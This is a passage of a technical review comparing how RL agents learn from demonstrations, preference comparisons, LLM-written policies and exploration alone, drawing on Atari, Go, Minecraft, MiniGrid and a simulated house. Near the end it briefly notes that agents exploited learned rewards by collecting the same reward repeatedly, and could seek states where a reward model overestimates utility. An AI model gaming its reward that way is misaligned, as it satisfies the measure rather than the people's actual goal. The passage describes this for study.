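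Here $\hat A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage in the agent's current play, $k$ is the number of updates, and $\lambda_1$ is below 1, so the imitation term gradually fades. Unlike kickstarting, this method trains the agent on later stages from the first update, whether or not it can reach them. Ramrakhya and colleagues note that the method was developed for controlling a robot hand, with only 25 demonstrations per task.

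They considered it impractical for their 77,000 demonstrations, whose images would fill more than two terabytes of memory. Alternating between replay and new play would also have doubled the time needed to collect experience. But rehearsal may not require every recording. Keeping one demonstration in a hundred would take only about 24 gigabytes, and Wołczyk and colleagues rehearsed on a subset of the original states. Nobody tested a small sample in the house task, so we don't know whether it would have been enough.

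### Letting a guide play the opening

Uchendu and colleagues avoid overwriting the original policy by freezing it. In their method, Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning (JSRL), this frozen *guide policy* plays the first $h$ steps of each episode, and a separate policy that is still learning plays the rest. At first, $h$ is close to the full length of the episode. When the two policies together perform well enough, $h$ decreases, until the learner plays the whole episode alone.

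In the drawer task, a guide that can open the drawer would let the learner start by practising how to place the object. When the learner later takes over opening the drawer too, it still continues to the end of the task, so it keeps practising placement. This resembles the backward method of Salimans and Chen, but it doesn't require a game that can restart from a saved moment. The guide also reaches slightly different states each time, which gives the learner more varied practice than a single recording would.

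The guide has to reach useful states but doesn't have to choose the best actions there. Uchendu and colleagues express this as a bound on how much more often an optimal policy $\pi^*$ visits any state than the guide $\pi^g$ does:

$$\frac{d_h^{\pi^*}(s)}{d_h^{\pi^g}(s)} \le C \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and step } h$$

Here $d_h^\pi(s)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $h$. If $C$ is finite, a simplified version of the method provably needs a number of samples that grows only polynomially with the episode's length, even if the learner explores by random actions. Without a guide, the same kind of exploration can need exponentially many samples.

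The tests used two simulated robot tasks, picking up any object and picking up a specified one. The robot received a reward only when it succeeded. QT-Opt, a Q-learning algorithm for robots, started with the demonstrations in its replay buffer. AW-Opt combines imitation with reinforcement learning. The table gives average success rates over three random seeds.

| Task | Demonstrations | Clone only | QT-Opt | AW-Opt | QT-Opt with JSRL |
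|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any object | 20 | 19% | 0% | 33% | 91% |
| Any object | 2,000 | 40% | 92% | 93% | 93% |
| Specified object | 20 | 5% | 29% | 44% | 54% |
| Specified object | 20,000 | 48% | 27% | 55% | 55% |

With 20 demonstrations, the learner reached 91% success even though its guide succeeded only 19% of the time. With 2,000, JSRL no longer outperformed AW-Opt when the task was to pick up any object, but it still led by 52% to 42% when the object was specified. AW-Opt caught up on that task only with 20,000 demonstrations. Uchendu and colleagues also tested a variant that chose $h$ at random for each episode. This variant learned more slowly at first but reached a similar final level, so good starting states seem to matter more than working backwards in order.

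JSRL needs a guide that makes some progress. Uchendu and colleagues note that a guide that stands still in a small maze could make learning slower than random exploration. JSRL also scored only 28.5 with the largest dataset when a simulated hand had to open a door, while the same algorithm without a guide scored 50.2.

### Which clones improve most?

Two clones with the same success rate can respond very differently to reinforcement learning. Ramrakhya and colleagues compared clones of human players with clones of two automatic demonstrators. One demonstrator followed the shortest path to the object, using a map that the robot doesn't have. The other explored the house without regard to the object, then went straight to the object once it came into view. Each dataset had about 12 million steps.

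To make the comparison fair, they chose versions of the three clones that each succeeded about 48% of the time in a set of training houses, then trained them all with the same reinforcement learning.

| Demonstrator | Clone of all recordings, new houses | Matched clone after reinforcement learning, new houses |
|---|---|---|
| Human players | 64.1% | 66.1% |
| Explorer | 44.9% | 51.3% |
| Shortest path | 6.4% | 43.6% |

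The clone of shortest paths improved a lot in the training houses but much less in new ones, which suggests that it learned those particular houses. People look for a bed where beds are likely to be, which helps in any house. More exploration data didn't close the gap, because the explorer's clones stopped improving after about 70,000 recordings. For this task, human demonstrations were a better start than recordings of thorough but aimless searching.

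The 77,000 human demonstrations took about 2,378 hours to collect, but fewer might have been enough. The final policy succeeded 66.4% of the time with 35,000 demonstrations and 70.4% with all 77,000. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate by about 10 percentage points for a policy cloned from 20,000 demonstrations and by 6.3 points for one cloned from the full set.

In 2025, Wagenmaker and colleagues proposed a coverage condition for preparing a clone for further training. It matters here because a KL penalty can protect only what the clone already does. If the clone gives a useful action zero probability, that action contributes nothing to the divergence above, and the penalty won't bring it back.

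Khan and colleagues tested whether a few rounds of DAgger before reinforcement learning helps. Their demonstrator was a pretrained model, so they could query it for the right action in any state the clone reached. In Lunar Lander, the agent reached a return of 200 after 83,000 steps, compared with 216,000 after cloning alone, and it never fell behind the agent that started from random weights. But in the larger maze it ended with a lower return, 0.360 compared with 0.471, and it also did worse at parking a simulated car.

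## What has been achieved without human demonstrations?

An agent that learns without human demonstrations has no imitated skills to forget, but it has to find its first rewards in some other way. Agents have done this in Montezuma's Revenge, Go and Minecraft, so demonstrations are not strictly necessary in any of these games. In each case, something else made rewards easier to find, such as saved game positions, decades of simulated play, an opponent of equal strength or simpler controls.

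### Going back before exploring further

An agent that follows a novelty bonus can leave a promising place too early, and its own random actions may kill it on the way back. Go-Explore, which researchers at Uber developed, avoids both problems by keeping a list of the places it has reached. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, shrink each screen to 11 by 8 pixels with eight shades of grey. Screens that look the same at this resolution count as one *cell*. For each cell, an archive holds the best route found so far and a saved copy of the game. The search repeats four steps:

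1. Choose a cell from the archive, favouring those with few visits.
2. Load its saved game.
3. Play 100 random actions, usually repeating the previous one.
4. Add any new cells to the archive, and replace an old route if the new one scores higher or is shorter.

Suppose a game has ten rooms in a row, and random play gets through each room once in 1,000 attempts. If every attempt starts from the first room, random play gets through all ten once in $10^{30}$ attempts. If each attempt starts from the furthest room reached so far, getting through all ten takes about 10,000 attempts in total. Unlike Salimans and Chen's backward method, this search needs no recording of a successful game.

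Go-Explore's search produces a fixed list of actions, which fails when the game behaves slightly differently. A second phase therefore trains a neural network with the backward method, using the routes from the search as demonstrations in place of human ones.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the resulting networks averaged over 43,000 points. When the researchers defined cells by the character's position, room, level and keys, the average rose to over 650,000, and the best network reached nearly 18 million, compared with a human record of about 1.2 million. Most of that score depended on people choosing which features of the game matter.

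The search also needs a simulator that can reload any saved moment, and a real robot can't jump back to an earlier state. In *First return, then explore* (2021), the same group trained a policy to travel back to a chosen cell instead of reloading it. This version averaged about 98,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge, again with hand-chosen cells.

### Novelty bonuses with the game's score

Agent57, from DeepMind, uses neither saved games nor hand-chosen features. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, train it on the game's score plus a novelty bonus:

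$$r = r_{\mathrm{game}} + \beta\, r_{\mathrm{episode}}\,\min\{\max\{\alpha, 1\}, 5\}$$

The term $r_{\mathrm{episode}}$ is high when the current screen differs from those earlier in the same episode. Its memory resets when the episode ends, so the agent earns a bonus again for passing through a familiar room in the next one. The factor $\alpha$ comes from random network distillation and raises the bonus in places that are new across all of training.

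The agent trains 32 versions of its policy, with different weights $\beta$ on novelty and different discount factors. A separate algorithm chooses which version to play next based on the game scores each has been getting. If exploratory versions score well, it picks them more often, and once points are easy to get, it can switch to versions that ignore novelty.

The table compares the two approaches with DQfD, which learned from human play. The Go-Explore scores come from runs in the 2021 study that used cells without hand-chosen features.

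| Player | Montezuma's Revenge | Private Eye | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQfD, with human demonstrations | 4,638 | 42,457 | 57 |
| Agent57 | 9,352 | 79,717 | 18,756 |
| Go-Explore | 43,791 | 95,756 | 6,954 |
| Human reference player | 4,753 | 69,571 | 6,464 |

Both agents beat DQfD in all three games. They also beat the human reference scores, but the one for Montezuma's Revenge was set by a much weaker player than the person who recorded DQfD's demonstrations. Go-Explore's networks got their scores in games that sometimes repeat the previous action, a condition under which Salimans and Chen's agent's score in Montezuma's Revenge fell to 10,000.

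Without demonstrations, agents needed an enormous amount of play. Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human reference in all 57 standard Atari games, but it needed 78 billion frames to pass it in the last one, Skiing. At 60 frames per second, that is about 41 years. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) reduced this to 390 million frames, or about 75 days. By comparison, the demonstrations for Montezuma's Revenge lasted 20 minutes. Running 75 days of play in a simulator can be easier than finding a good player, but on a physical machine it usually won't be.

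### An opponent of equal strength

AlphaGo learned to predict expert moves before it trained by playing against itself. Its successor AlphaGo Zero started from random weights and learned only from self-play, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) describe in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*. The only reward in Go is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and although it comes only after a long delay, every game has a winner and so produces a reward.

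If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the result of a player who wins with probability $p$ has variance $4p(1-p)$. A beginner who beats a professional once in a million games loses almost every game, and the variance is 0.000004. Against a copy of itself, the beginner wins about half the time and the variance is 1, the highest possible. Because the copy improves at the same rate as the player, self-play supplies a series of increasingly strong opponents, each beatable when the player first meets it.

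AlphaGo Zero gets more from each game than the result. Before every move it runs 1,600 simulated continuations, which usually give a better choice of move than the network's first guess. Training then minimises, apart from a small penalty on large weights,

$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a)$$

where $z$ is the result of the game, $v$ is the network's prediction of it, $\pi(a)$ is the share of the search devoted to move $a$, and $p(a)$ is the network's probability for that move. The second term has the form of the cloning loss, with the search in the role of the demonstrator. As the network improves, so does the search that it imitates.

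After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained the same type of network to predict human moves. This second network played better at first and always predicted human moves more accurately, but the self-taught network overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours.

AlphaGo Master is a closer test of starting from human data, because it used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but began with human games. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master also used hand-designed board features, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the human games, but they clearly gave no lasting advantage that self-play couldn't match.

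None of this carries over easily to Minecraft's diamond task. AlphaGo Zero's search relies on exact rules that give the result of any move, and the diamond task has no opponent that could improve along with the agent. Developers sometimes use human data even when a task has an opponent. DeepMind built AlphaStar two years after AlphaGo Zero, and every agent in its league started from human play.

### Practising inside a learned model

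DreamerV3, an agent from Google DeepMind, learns an approximation of its environment's rules because it has no exact rules to search with. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) train a *world model* alongside an actor and a critic while the agent plays. The world model compresses each screen into a short code and, given the agent's action, predicts the next code, the reward and whether the episode continues.

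The actor and critic learn from *imagined rollouts*. Training takes a moment from stored play, and from there the actor and the world model continue for 15 steps without running the game. The actor picks an action, the model predicts the result, and so on. In its simplest form, the estimated return is

$$\hat R = \sum_{k=0}^{14} \gamma^k\, \hat r_k + \gamma^{15}\, v(s_{15})$$

where $\hat r_k$ is the predicted reward, $v(s_{15})$ is the critic's value for the last imagined state, and $\gamma = 0.997$. Suppose the model predicts that the agent will craft a pickaxe in ten steps, for a reward of 1, and the critic values the state at the end of the rollout at 3. The estimate is $0.970 + 2.868 \approx 3.84$. The actual algorithm averages estimates over several horizons.

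Training on imagined steps gets a lot of practice out of each real one. In Minecraft, each real step is used in training about 32 times, and each time it can start a rollout of 15 imagined steps. One real step can therefore lead to about 480 imagined steps, and a run of 100 million real steps to about 48 billion.

The agent can't discover a reward in imagination that it has never received, though, because the reward predictor learns from real play. The actor still has to get its first log by acting at random, which a bonus for varied actions encourages. Many algorithms rescale their estimated advantages to a standard size. If no reward is within reach, the estimates might differ only by noise of about 0.01, which rescaling could raise to 1, enough to outweigh the bonus. DreamerV3 shrinks large returns but never enlarges small ones, so the bonus keeps driving exploration until real rewards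 appear.

Hafner and colleagues trained ten DreamerV3 agents in Minecraft from random weights, and all ten found a diamond within 100 million steps. To their knowledge, DreamerV3 is the first algorithm to do this without human data or a curriculum of easier tasks. Three standard algorithms, IMPALA, Rainbow and PPO, never found a diamond under the same conditions.

Finding one diamond during training doesn't show that an agent can find them reliably. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same study, reports that at 100 million steps the agents got a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes. An episode lasts up to 30 minutes, and Scientific American (2025) reports that an expert needs 20 to 30 minutes to get a diamond. A training run fits about 2,800 full-length episodes, so an agent with a constant success rate of only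 0.4% would still find about 11 diamonds. The rate was still rising when training stopped.

### How the game was made easier

DreamerV3 collected diamonds, whereas Baker and colleagues' agent, which started from random weights, barely collected sticks. The two agents played under very different conditions, so these results don't necessarily contradict each other.

| | DreamerV3 | Baker and colleagues' best agent |
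|---|---|---|
| Human play | None | About 70,000 hours of video, labelled with the help of 1,962 hours of recorded actions |
| Input | 64 by 64 pixels, item counts, health and hunger | 128 by 128 pixels |
| Controls | 25 actions, one at a time | Keyboard and mouse, in combination |
| Crafting | One action | Dragging items in a menu |
| Breaking a block | A few steps | 60 steps for a log |
| Rewards | 1 for each of 12 items | Larger rewards for later items, some for several copies |
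| Episode | Up to 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Practice | 100 million steps | 16.8 billion steps |
| Episodes with a diamond | 0.4% | Almost 20% |

The faster block-breaking may matter most. Hafner and colleagues calculate that with 25 equally likely actions, the chance of holding the attack button for the 400 steps that a wood block can require is about $10^{-560}$. For the 60 steps that Baker and colleagues give, the chance is still only $10^{-84}$. If a block breaks after three steps, the chance is one in 15,625, so an agent that takes 100 million steps will succeed many times. Hafner and colleagues argue, reasonably, that holding down a button isn't what makes Minecraft interesting as a research problem, but doing so is also one of the first things an agent learns from cloning.

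Both agents relied on intermediate rewards. Experienced players take about 24,000 steps to get a diamond, and DreamerV3's discount factor reduces a reward of 1 that far ahead to about $5 \times 10^{-32}$ at the start. The item rewards also encode human knowledge, since someone had to list the twelve items on the way to a diamond.

The standard algorithms' results indicate roughly how much the conditions helped. At 100 million steps, PPO averaged a return of 5.1, Rainbow 6.3, IMPALA 7.1 and DreamerV3 9.1. Each item is worth 1 point and changes in health add or subtract a little, so even PPO typically obtained about five items without demonstrations. DreamerV3's world model accounted for the increase from about seven items to nine and the occasional diamond.

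We therefore can't compare the 0.4% with the 20%, or use DreamerV3 to show that Baker and colleagues' demonstrations were unnecessary. The result does show that demonstrations aren't needed for diamonds once the controls are simple and each item earns a reward. DreamerV3 took nine days on one graphics processor, while Baker and colleagues used 720 for nine days on cloning alone. A fair test would give both agents the same controls, which neither study did.

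Atari games test DreamerV3 without item rewards. In the 2023 version of their paper, Hafner and colleagues report that it scored 26,432 in Private Eye, 1,852 in Montezuma's Revenge and 0 in Pitfall after 200 million frames. Its Private Eye score was much higher than the 154 that PDD DQN reached without demonstrations, but it scored lower than DQfD in all three games. A world model helps an agent learn from rewards it has already found more than it helps the agent find them.

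*Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (2025) describes a newer agent that outperforms DreamerV3 in Craftax-classic, a smaller, two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft. After one million steps, the agent earned 69.7% of the possible reward, compared with 53.2% for DreamerV3 and 65.0% for human players. It learns from both real and imagined play. As in Minecraft, rewards for intermediate achievements guide the agent, so the game tests efficient learning more than the search for one distant reward.

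### Diamonds without playing the game

Dreamer 4 has a similar name but makes a nearly opposite trade. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, never let it practise in Minecraft. It learned from 2,541 hours of the recordings that Baker and colleagues had paid contractors to make. Training had three phases:

1. A world model learned to predict the video from past frames and the player's actions.
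2. The same network learned to imitate the players' actions and to predict rewards for 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a furnace.
3. Reinforcement learning improved the imitated policy on rollouts inside the world model, with a KL penalty for moving away from the clone.

Dreamer 4's imagined rollouts begin at moments from the human recordings. Some come late in the game, when the player already has an iron pickaxe, so the agent can practise looking for diamonds before it can make the pickaxe itself. Dreamer 4 thus replaces practice in the game with imagined practice, but it depends on demonstrations for its world model, starting policy and starting positions.

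Hafner and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 real episodes of 60 minutes, with mouse and keyboard controls and normal block-breaking. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the agent obtained each item.

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron ingot | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues' early-game clone | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Clone from random weights | 53.8 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
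| Clone built on Gemma 3, a model of images and text | 76.7 | 22.5 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| Clone built on the world model | 89.4 | 27.8 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Dreamer 4 | 90.1 | 39.5 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

The last two rows show what reinforcement learning in imagination added. It raised the rate for iron pickaxes from 16.9% to 29.0% and cut the average time to reach one in successful episodes from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. The diamond result is based on seven successful episodes. If the two agents were equally good, one of them would get all seven successes with a probability of about 1.6%, so the difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

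Starting the clone from the world model instead of random weights produced a larger gain before any reinforcement learning, raising its success rate for iron pickaxes from 0.6% to 16.9%. Predicting video seems to teach a network things about the game that predicting actions alone does not.

The agents in the last four rows also had a written plan during the test, with 25 step-by-step instructions that started with ten logs and ended with diamonds. Without these instructions, a clone built on the world model made an iron pickaxe in only 0.1% of episodes, but a stone pickaxe in 38.4%. Baker and colleagues' clone, also without instructions, never made a stone pickaxe.

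Practice in the real game is far more effective for the last steps. It brought Baker and colleagues' agent to almost 20%, with similar controls and much shorter episodes. Dreamer 4's world model has a memory of only 9.6 seconds and sometimes changes the items in the inventory, so a policy trained inside it practises in a slightly inaccurate version of Minecraft. Reaching 0.7% without any practice in the real game may still be the more useful result where trial and error is dangerous, as with many robots.

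The world model may also need fewer recorded actions than the experiment used. Hafner and colleagues trained versions on all the video but only some of the players' actions, then measured how much the actions improved predictions of the next frames. By one measure of image accuracy, 10 hours of actions gave 53% of the improvement from the full 2,541 hours, and 100 hours gave 85%. However, they did not train a diamond-seeking agent on so few actions, and cloning a policy would still require actions from somewhere.

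### Demonstrations written by a language model

A language model can supply the demonstrations instead of a person, much as a pretrained model did for Khan and colleagues. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, Kadkol and Wong (2026) ask a language model to write a short program that plays the game, using rules such as "if the key is directly ahead and the door is closed, pick up the key". Running the program produces as many demonstrations as needed, without further calls to the language model.

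The first method begins by training a DQN agent's value network only on episodes in which the program succeeds. The agent then starts to play, sometimes following the program. With an exploration rate of 20%, for instance, it takes a random action 10% of the time, follows the program 10% of the time and otherwise takes the action it values most. The agent follows the program less often as the exploration rate falls.

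They tested this in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, with five random seeds. In one task, the agent has to move an obstacle, fetch a key, unlock a door, drop the key and pick up a box in the next room. Ordinary DQN stayed near zero for most of training on this task and on two simpler ones with a locked door, while the agents with the program's help learned much earlier. The benefit was smaller in an empty room, where DQN can find the goal by itself. The helped agents had both a warm start and advice during play, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

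The programs often contain mistakes, such as walking in circles, and an agent that learns from their actions may have to unlearn them. Kadkol and Wong's second method passes on only the value of situations. They clone the program, let the clone play, and train a network $V(o)$ to predict the return from each observation. They then set

$$Q(o,a) = V(o) \quad \text{for every action } a$$

so the agent begins with no preference among actions. Suppose one action leads to a square with a value of 0.8 and another to a square with a value of 0.3. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and no immediate reward, the Q-learning targets are 0.79 and 0.30, and the agent learns to prefer the first action even if the program always took the second. Failed episodes are useful here too, because they show which situations tend to end badly.

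To test this, Kadkol and Wong took a program that solves the key, door and box task and replaced one or two of its skills, such as finding the key, with random actions. They report that even advice from this impaired program made learning considerably faster than with ordinary DQN. But the clone has to get the box occasionally, because otherwise every return is zero and $V$ is zero everywhere.

People still contributed to these programs by describing the task and sometimes a strategy, and by giving hints when the first attempt failed. For the second method, they also provided ready-made commands such as "go to the key", which handle the difficult step of finding a route from what the agent sees. The language model learned from human writing, so human knowledge reaches the agent as text instead of recorded play.

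In Minecraft, an agent called Voyager uses a language model in a similar way, and Hafner and colleagues note that it obtains items about as advanced as those DreamerV3 obtains. Voyager calls commands from a library built for the game, including one that explores until it finds a resource and one that mines a chosen material up to 32 metres away. The language model makes the plan, but the library already contains most of the skills that Baker and colleagues' agent had to learn from videos.

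## When are preferences enough, and when are demonstrations needed?

Preferences are enough when the agent's early attempts differ in ways that a person can see and rank. A simulated robot that flails at random sometimes tips a little further backwards than usual, and a person can keep choosing the clips where this happens until the robot learns to do a backflip. If every early attempt fails in the same way, people have nothing to rank. The agent then needs demonstrations, or enough exploration to produce better attempts by itself.

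### A backflip in under an hour

Christiano and colleagues trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. The agent started from random weights with no programmed reward, and learned from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of human time. They used 800 comparisons to teach Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach an agent to drive level with the other cars in Enduro. The researchers made all these comparisons themselves, and people less familiar with the method might need more.

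The backflip is a good task for learning from preferences because it is easy to recognise but hard to demonstrate. A demonstrator would have to control each joint of a body quite unlike a human one.

On tasks with a known reward, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description and then compared clips, taking three to five seconds per comparison. With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched reinforcement learning with the real reward on eight simulated robot tasks. In Enduro, the agent trained on contractors' comparisons beat the same algorithm trained on the real score. That algorithm rarely passes another car by random exploration, but the contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing one. Human judgement thus solved an exploration problem without a demonstration, in a game where progress is gradual and visible. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human comparisons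 never learned to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to judge.

### Exploring before the first comparison

Clips of random play are hard to judge and show only a small part of what the agent could do. The method in *PEBBLE* therefore begins with exploration:

1. For 10,000 steps, the agent explores with a simpler version of APT's intrinsic reward, the logarithm of the distance to the $k$-th nearest past state.
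2. A teacher compares pairs of clips, and a reward model trains on the answers. The method favours pairs for which the model's predicted probability is close to 50%.
3. The agent trains on the predicted reward, using an algorithm that can reuse old experience. Steps 2 and 3 then alternate.

Reusing experience is a problem when the reward model keeps changing. Suppose an early version gives a reward of 0.8 for leaning forward, and a later version gives 0.1. The stored steps would still carry the old 0.8, and the agent would keep learning to lean. PEBBLE avoids this by recalculating the reward of every stored step whenever the model changes.

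The main tests used a program as the teacher. With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE matched an agent trained on the real reward in three walking and running tasks. A version of Christiano and colleagues' method did not match its own counterpart trained on the real reward, even with 2,100 comparisons.

An ablation on the four-legged robot's walking task measured what each part of PEBBLE contributed, with 1,400 comparisons and ten runs per condition. Recalculating old rewards improved performance significantly. Adding the exploration phase made learning even faster and raised final performance. The exploration phase also helped the older method on two of the three tasks, so its benefit doesn't depend on the rest of PEBBLE.

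Hopper learned a backflip from only 50 comparisons, with the researchers as teachers. Christiano and colleagues had used 900, but neither team reports how few would have been enough, so we can't conclude that the number needed fell eighteen-fold.

Unlike in Montezuma's Revenge and Minecraft, rewards in these control tasks rise gradually as a robot moves faster or gets closer to its target, so almost any two clips differ in reward and the teacher nearly always has a preference. In Montezuma's Revenge, 10,000 steps of random play would contain a reward only about 2% of the time. Exploring for novelty might do better. PEBBLE's results show that exploration makes comparisons more useful when rewards are already easy to find, but not whether such a short exploration phase would reach the key.

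### What the theory requires of exploration

Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, prove that a similar plan can work with few questions to a teacher, even if rewards are rare. The agent first explores without a reward and stores its experience. The teacher then judges single steps instead of comparing clips, labeling selected state-action pairs as good (a reward of 1) or bad (0). The agent calculates a policy from the stored experience without collecting more.

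The teacher can make mistakes. Let $f^*(z)$ be the probability that the teacher calls the pair $z$ good. The true reward is 1 if this probability is above one half, and the proof requires the probability to differ from one half by more than some margin $\Delta$ for every pair. If the teacher has at least an 80% chance of being right on every pair, the margin is about 0.3. A teacher who is right 51% of the time has a margin of 0.01 and is almost useless.

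To choose questions, the algorithm looks for disagreement among the candidates for $f^*$ that are still plausible. The value of asking about $z$ is

$$b_k(z) = \sup_{f,f'}\,|f(z)-f'(z)|$$

where $f$ and $f'$ range over all pairs of candidates that nearly agree on the earlier questions. If two such candidates give 0.9 and 0.2 for a new state-action pair, a label there will help to rule one out. If all of them give about 0.9, asking is a waste of the teacher's time.

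The number of questions is of order

$$H\,\dim_R^2$$

up to logarithms, where $H$ is the episode length and $\dim_R$ measures how complicated the reward function can be. If the teacher's answers depend on ten known features, $\dim_R$ is about 10, and an episode of 60 steps gives $60 \times 10^2 = 6{,}000$ questions before constants. Neither the complexity of the environment nor the desired precision appears in this bound. Rewards are only 0 or 1, so once the labels are right, the teacher has nothing more to add. A more precise policy then takes more exploration, which costs no human time.

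The agent can still need an enormous amount of exploration, though. In the result of Jin and colleagues, this amount grows with the square of the number of states. In the maze that forks 20 times, the teacher can recognise the rewarded dead end, but the agent has to reach it first, which takes about a million attempts, whereas one demonstration would lead it straight there. The theorem also assumes a known class of functions that includes the teacher's true response, which is hard to guarantee for a network that learns from images.

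Preference judgements are enough, even when rewards are rare, if the environment is small and exploring it takes few resources. The same stored data can be reused for a second task, which needs only new labels.

### 750 bits an hour or 225,000

Demonstrations seem to contain far more information than comparisons. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. Ibarz and colleagues assume 750 comparisons an hour. Their Atari agents act 15 times a second and choose from 18 actions, so an hour of comparing and an hour of play carry at most

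$$750 \times \log_2 2 = 750 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 15 \times 3600 \times \log_2 18 \approx 225{,}000$$

bits. Play therefore seems to have an advantage of 300 to 1.

Both numbers are upper limits, because a comparison carries a full bit only if the answer is unpredictable and correct. The annotators in that study mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs, and those errors alone reduce 750 bits to between 400 and 535. If only one clip in 100 contains a reward, nearly every answer is a tie. Even if a tie counts as a third possible answer, each comparison carries only about 0.16 bits, or 120 bits an hour. PEBBLE favours uncertain pairs to get closer to the limit, since an answer carries only about 0.08 bits if the reward model already gives one clip a 99% chance of winning.

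The figure for play assumes that all 18 actions are equally likely at every step, whatever the player did before, but real players hold buttons down. If a player repeats the previous action 95% of the time and otherwise picks any of the other 17 with equal probability, each action carries about 0.49 bits, and an hour of play carries about 26,500 bits.

Most of those bits also carry little information about the goal, since they record details such as when the player hesitated, which side of the ladder they preferred and how early they jumped. In the maze of forks, 20 bits are enough to specify the route. A demonstration provides all 20, along with a lot of irrelevant detail. Comparisons of complete attempts provide almost none, because in nearly every pair both attempts end in dead ends. A judge who knows the route could guide the agent from fork to fork by preferring whichever attempt stayed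 on it longer, but that judge knows enough to demonstrate the route instead.

Ibarz and colleagues found that adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance, a much smaller saving than one would expect from the ceilings.

### Thousands of hours of play, and one missing fact

Demonstrations can also contain a lot of information and still omit the goal. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied the opening of the console game *Bleeding Edge*. Players start at one of four points on an island and run to one of three jumppads, which launch them to different parts of the main map. The researchers wanted an agent that always takes one particular jumppad.

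A policy cloned from 9,875 hours of ordinary human play reached a jumppad in 56% of episodes, while a random policy never reached one. Further cloning on 300 selected runs, 100 to each jumppad, raised this to 89%. But the agent still used all three jumppads, as people do, and no amount of such data would show which one the designers wanted it to use. Identifying that jumppad takes only $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits of information, which preference comparisons can supply.

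A program compared the agent's attempts, ranking those that reached the chosen jumppad first, those that reached another one second and failures last. Within each group, it preferred faster attempts. About 100 comparisons were enough to train a reward model that predicted over 90% of new ones correctly. The reward model worked better with the cloned agent's internal features than with random ones, so the recordings also made the comparisons more useful.

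The agent then trained on the predicted reward with reinforcement learning. After 9,600 episodes, about a day of play, it took the left jumppad consistently. When the target was the right jumppad, the same training reached a success rate of only about 40%.

The reason was poor coverage. Only 1% of the cloned agent's successful runs to the right jumppad began from the right-hand starting points. Half of all episodes began there, and in those the agent almost never received the reward it was meant to learn from. An agent that learned perfectly from the left-hand starting points and nothing from the others would succeed 50% of the time.

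The selected runs had made the agent more reliable but less varied. When Jelley and colleagues started from the original clone instead, the left and right jumppads were closer to equally easy to learn, but the final success rate was lower. Their better solution was to first clone the 20% of recorded attempts with the highest predicted reward, then start reinforcement learning. The agent then learned to take the right jumppad within the same day of play.

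This case clearly called for both preferences and demonstrations. Random attempts would all have failed equally, so comparing them would have given no information, and the recorded demonstrations alone could not identify the goal. It was also an easy case, because a program could detect success and supplied every label.

### Marking progress in a virtual house

In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) used judgements from real people on tasks that would be hard to program. Their agents follow spoken-style requests in a simulated house, such as putting a roll of tissue in the bathtub. The researchers first trained an agent to imitate recordings of one person giving instructions and another carrying them out. Then people gave instructions to this agent, and raters watched recordings and marked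 the moments when it made progress or a mistake.

The reward model compares two moments in the same episode, because the rooms and requests varied too much for raters to compare separate episodes. It assigns a utility $U_t$ to everything up to time $t$, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two utilities into the probability that the later moment is better. A rater's positive mark between the two moments means the later one is better, and a negative mark means it is worse. The agent's reward is the change in utility at each step, $r_t = U_{t+1}-U_t$.

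Suppose picking up the tissue roll raises the utility from 0.2 to 1.4. The agent earns 1.2 for picking it up and nothing for continuing to hold it. If dropping the roll brings the utility back to 0.2, the agent loses the 1.2, so repeating the cycle earns nothing overall. This makes it harder to collect the same reward repeatedly, as agents did with some of the learned rewards in Montezuma's Revenge. The agent can still exploit the model by looking for situations where the model's utility estimate is too high.

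In live tests, people judged 89% of the final agent's interactions successful, which was 92% or 93% of the human rate (the paper gives both figures). The agent did significantly better than one trained only by cloning, and succeeded about twice as often on a test of placing one object next to another. Agents trained on programmed rewards for six test tasks did well on those tasks but poorly with people, whose requests were much more varied.

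In a further experiment on building towers, the researchers collected new judgements of the improved agent and trained it again, after which it scored better than people did. So judgements can make a cloned agent better than its demonstrators, at least on a narrow task.

The judgements took a lot of human work. Raters made about 5.1 million marks on 364,690 five-minute episodes, which would take about 30,000 hours to watch once at normal speed. Abramson and colleagues also warn that raters may focus on what looks good at the moment, which would discourage an agent from accepting a temporary setback to achieve something later. The agent kept imitating human recordings during reinforcement learning, and the main comparison was with cloning alone, so the results don't show how well the same judgements would have worked without demonstrations.

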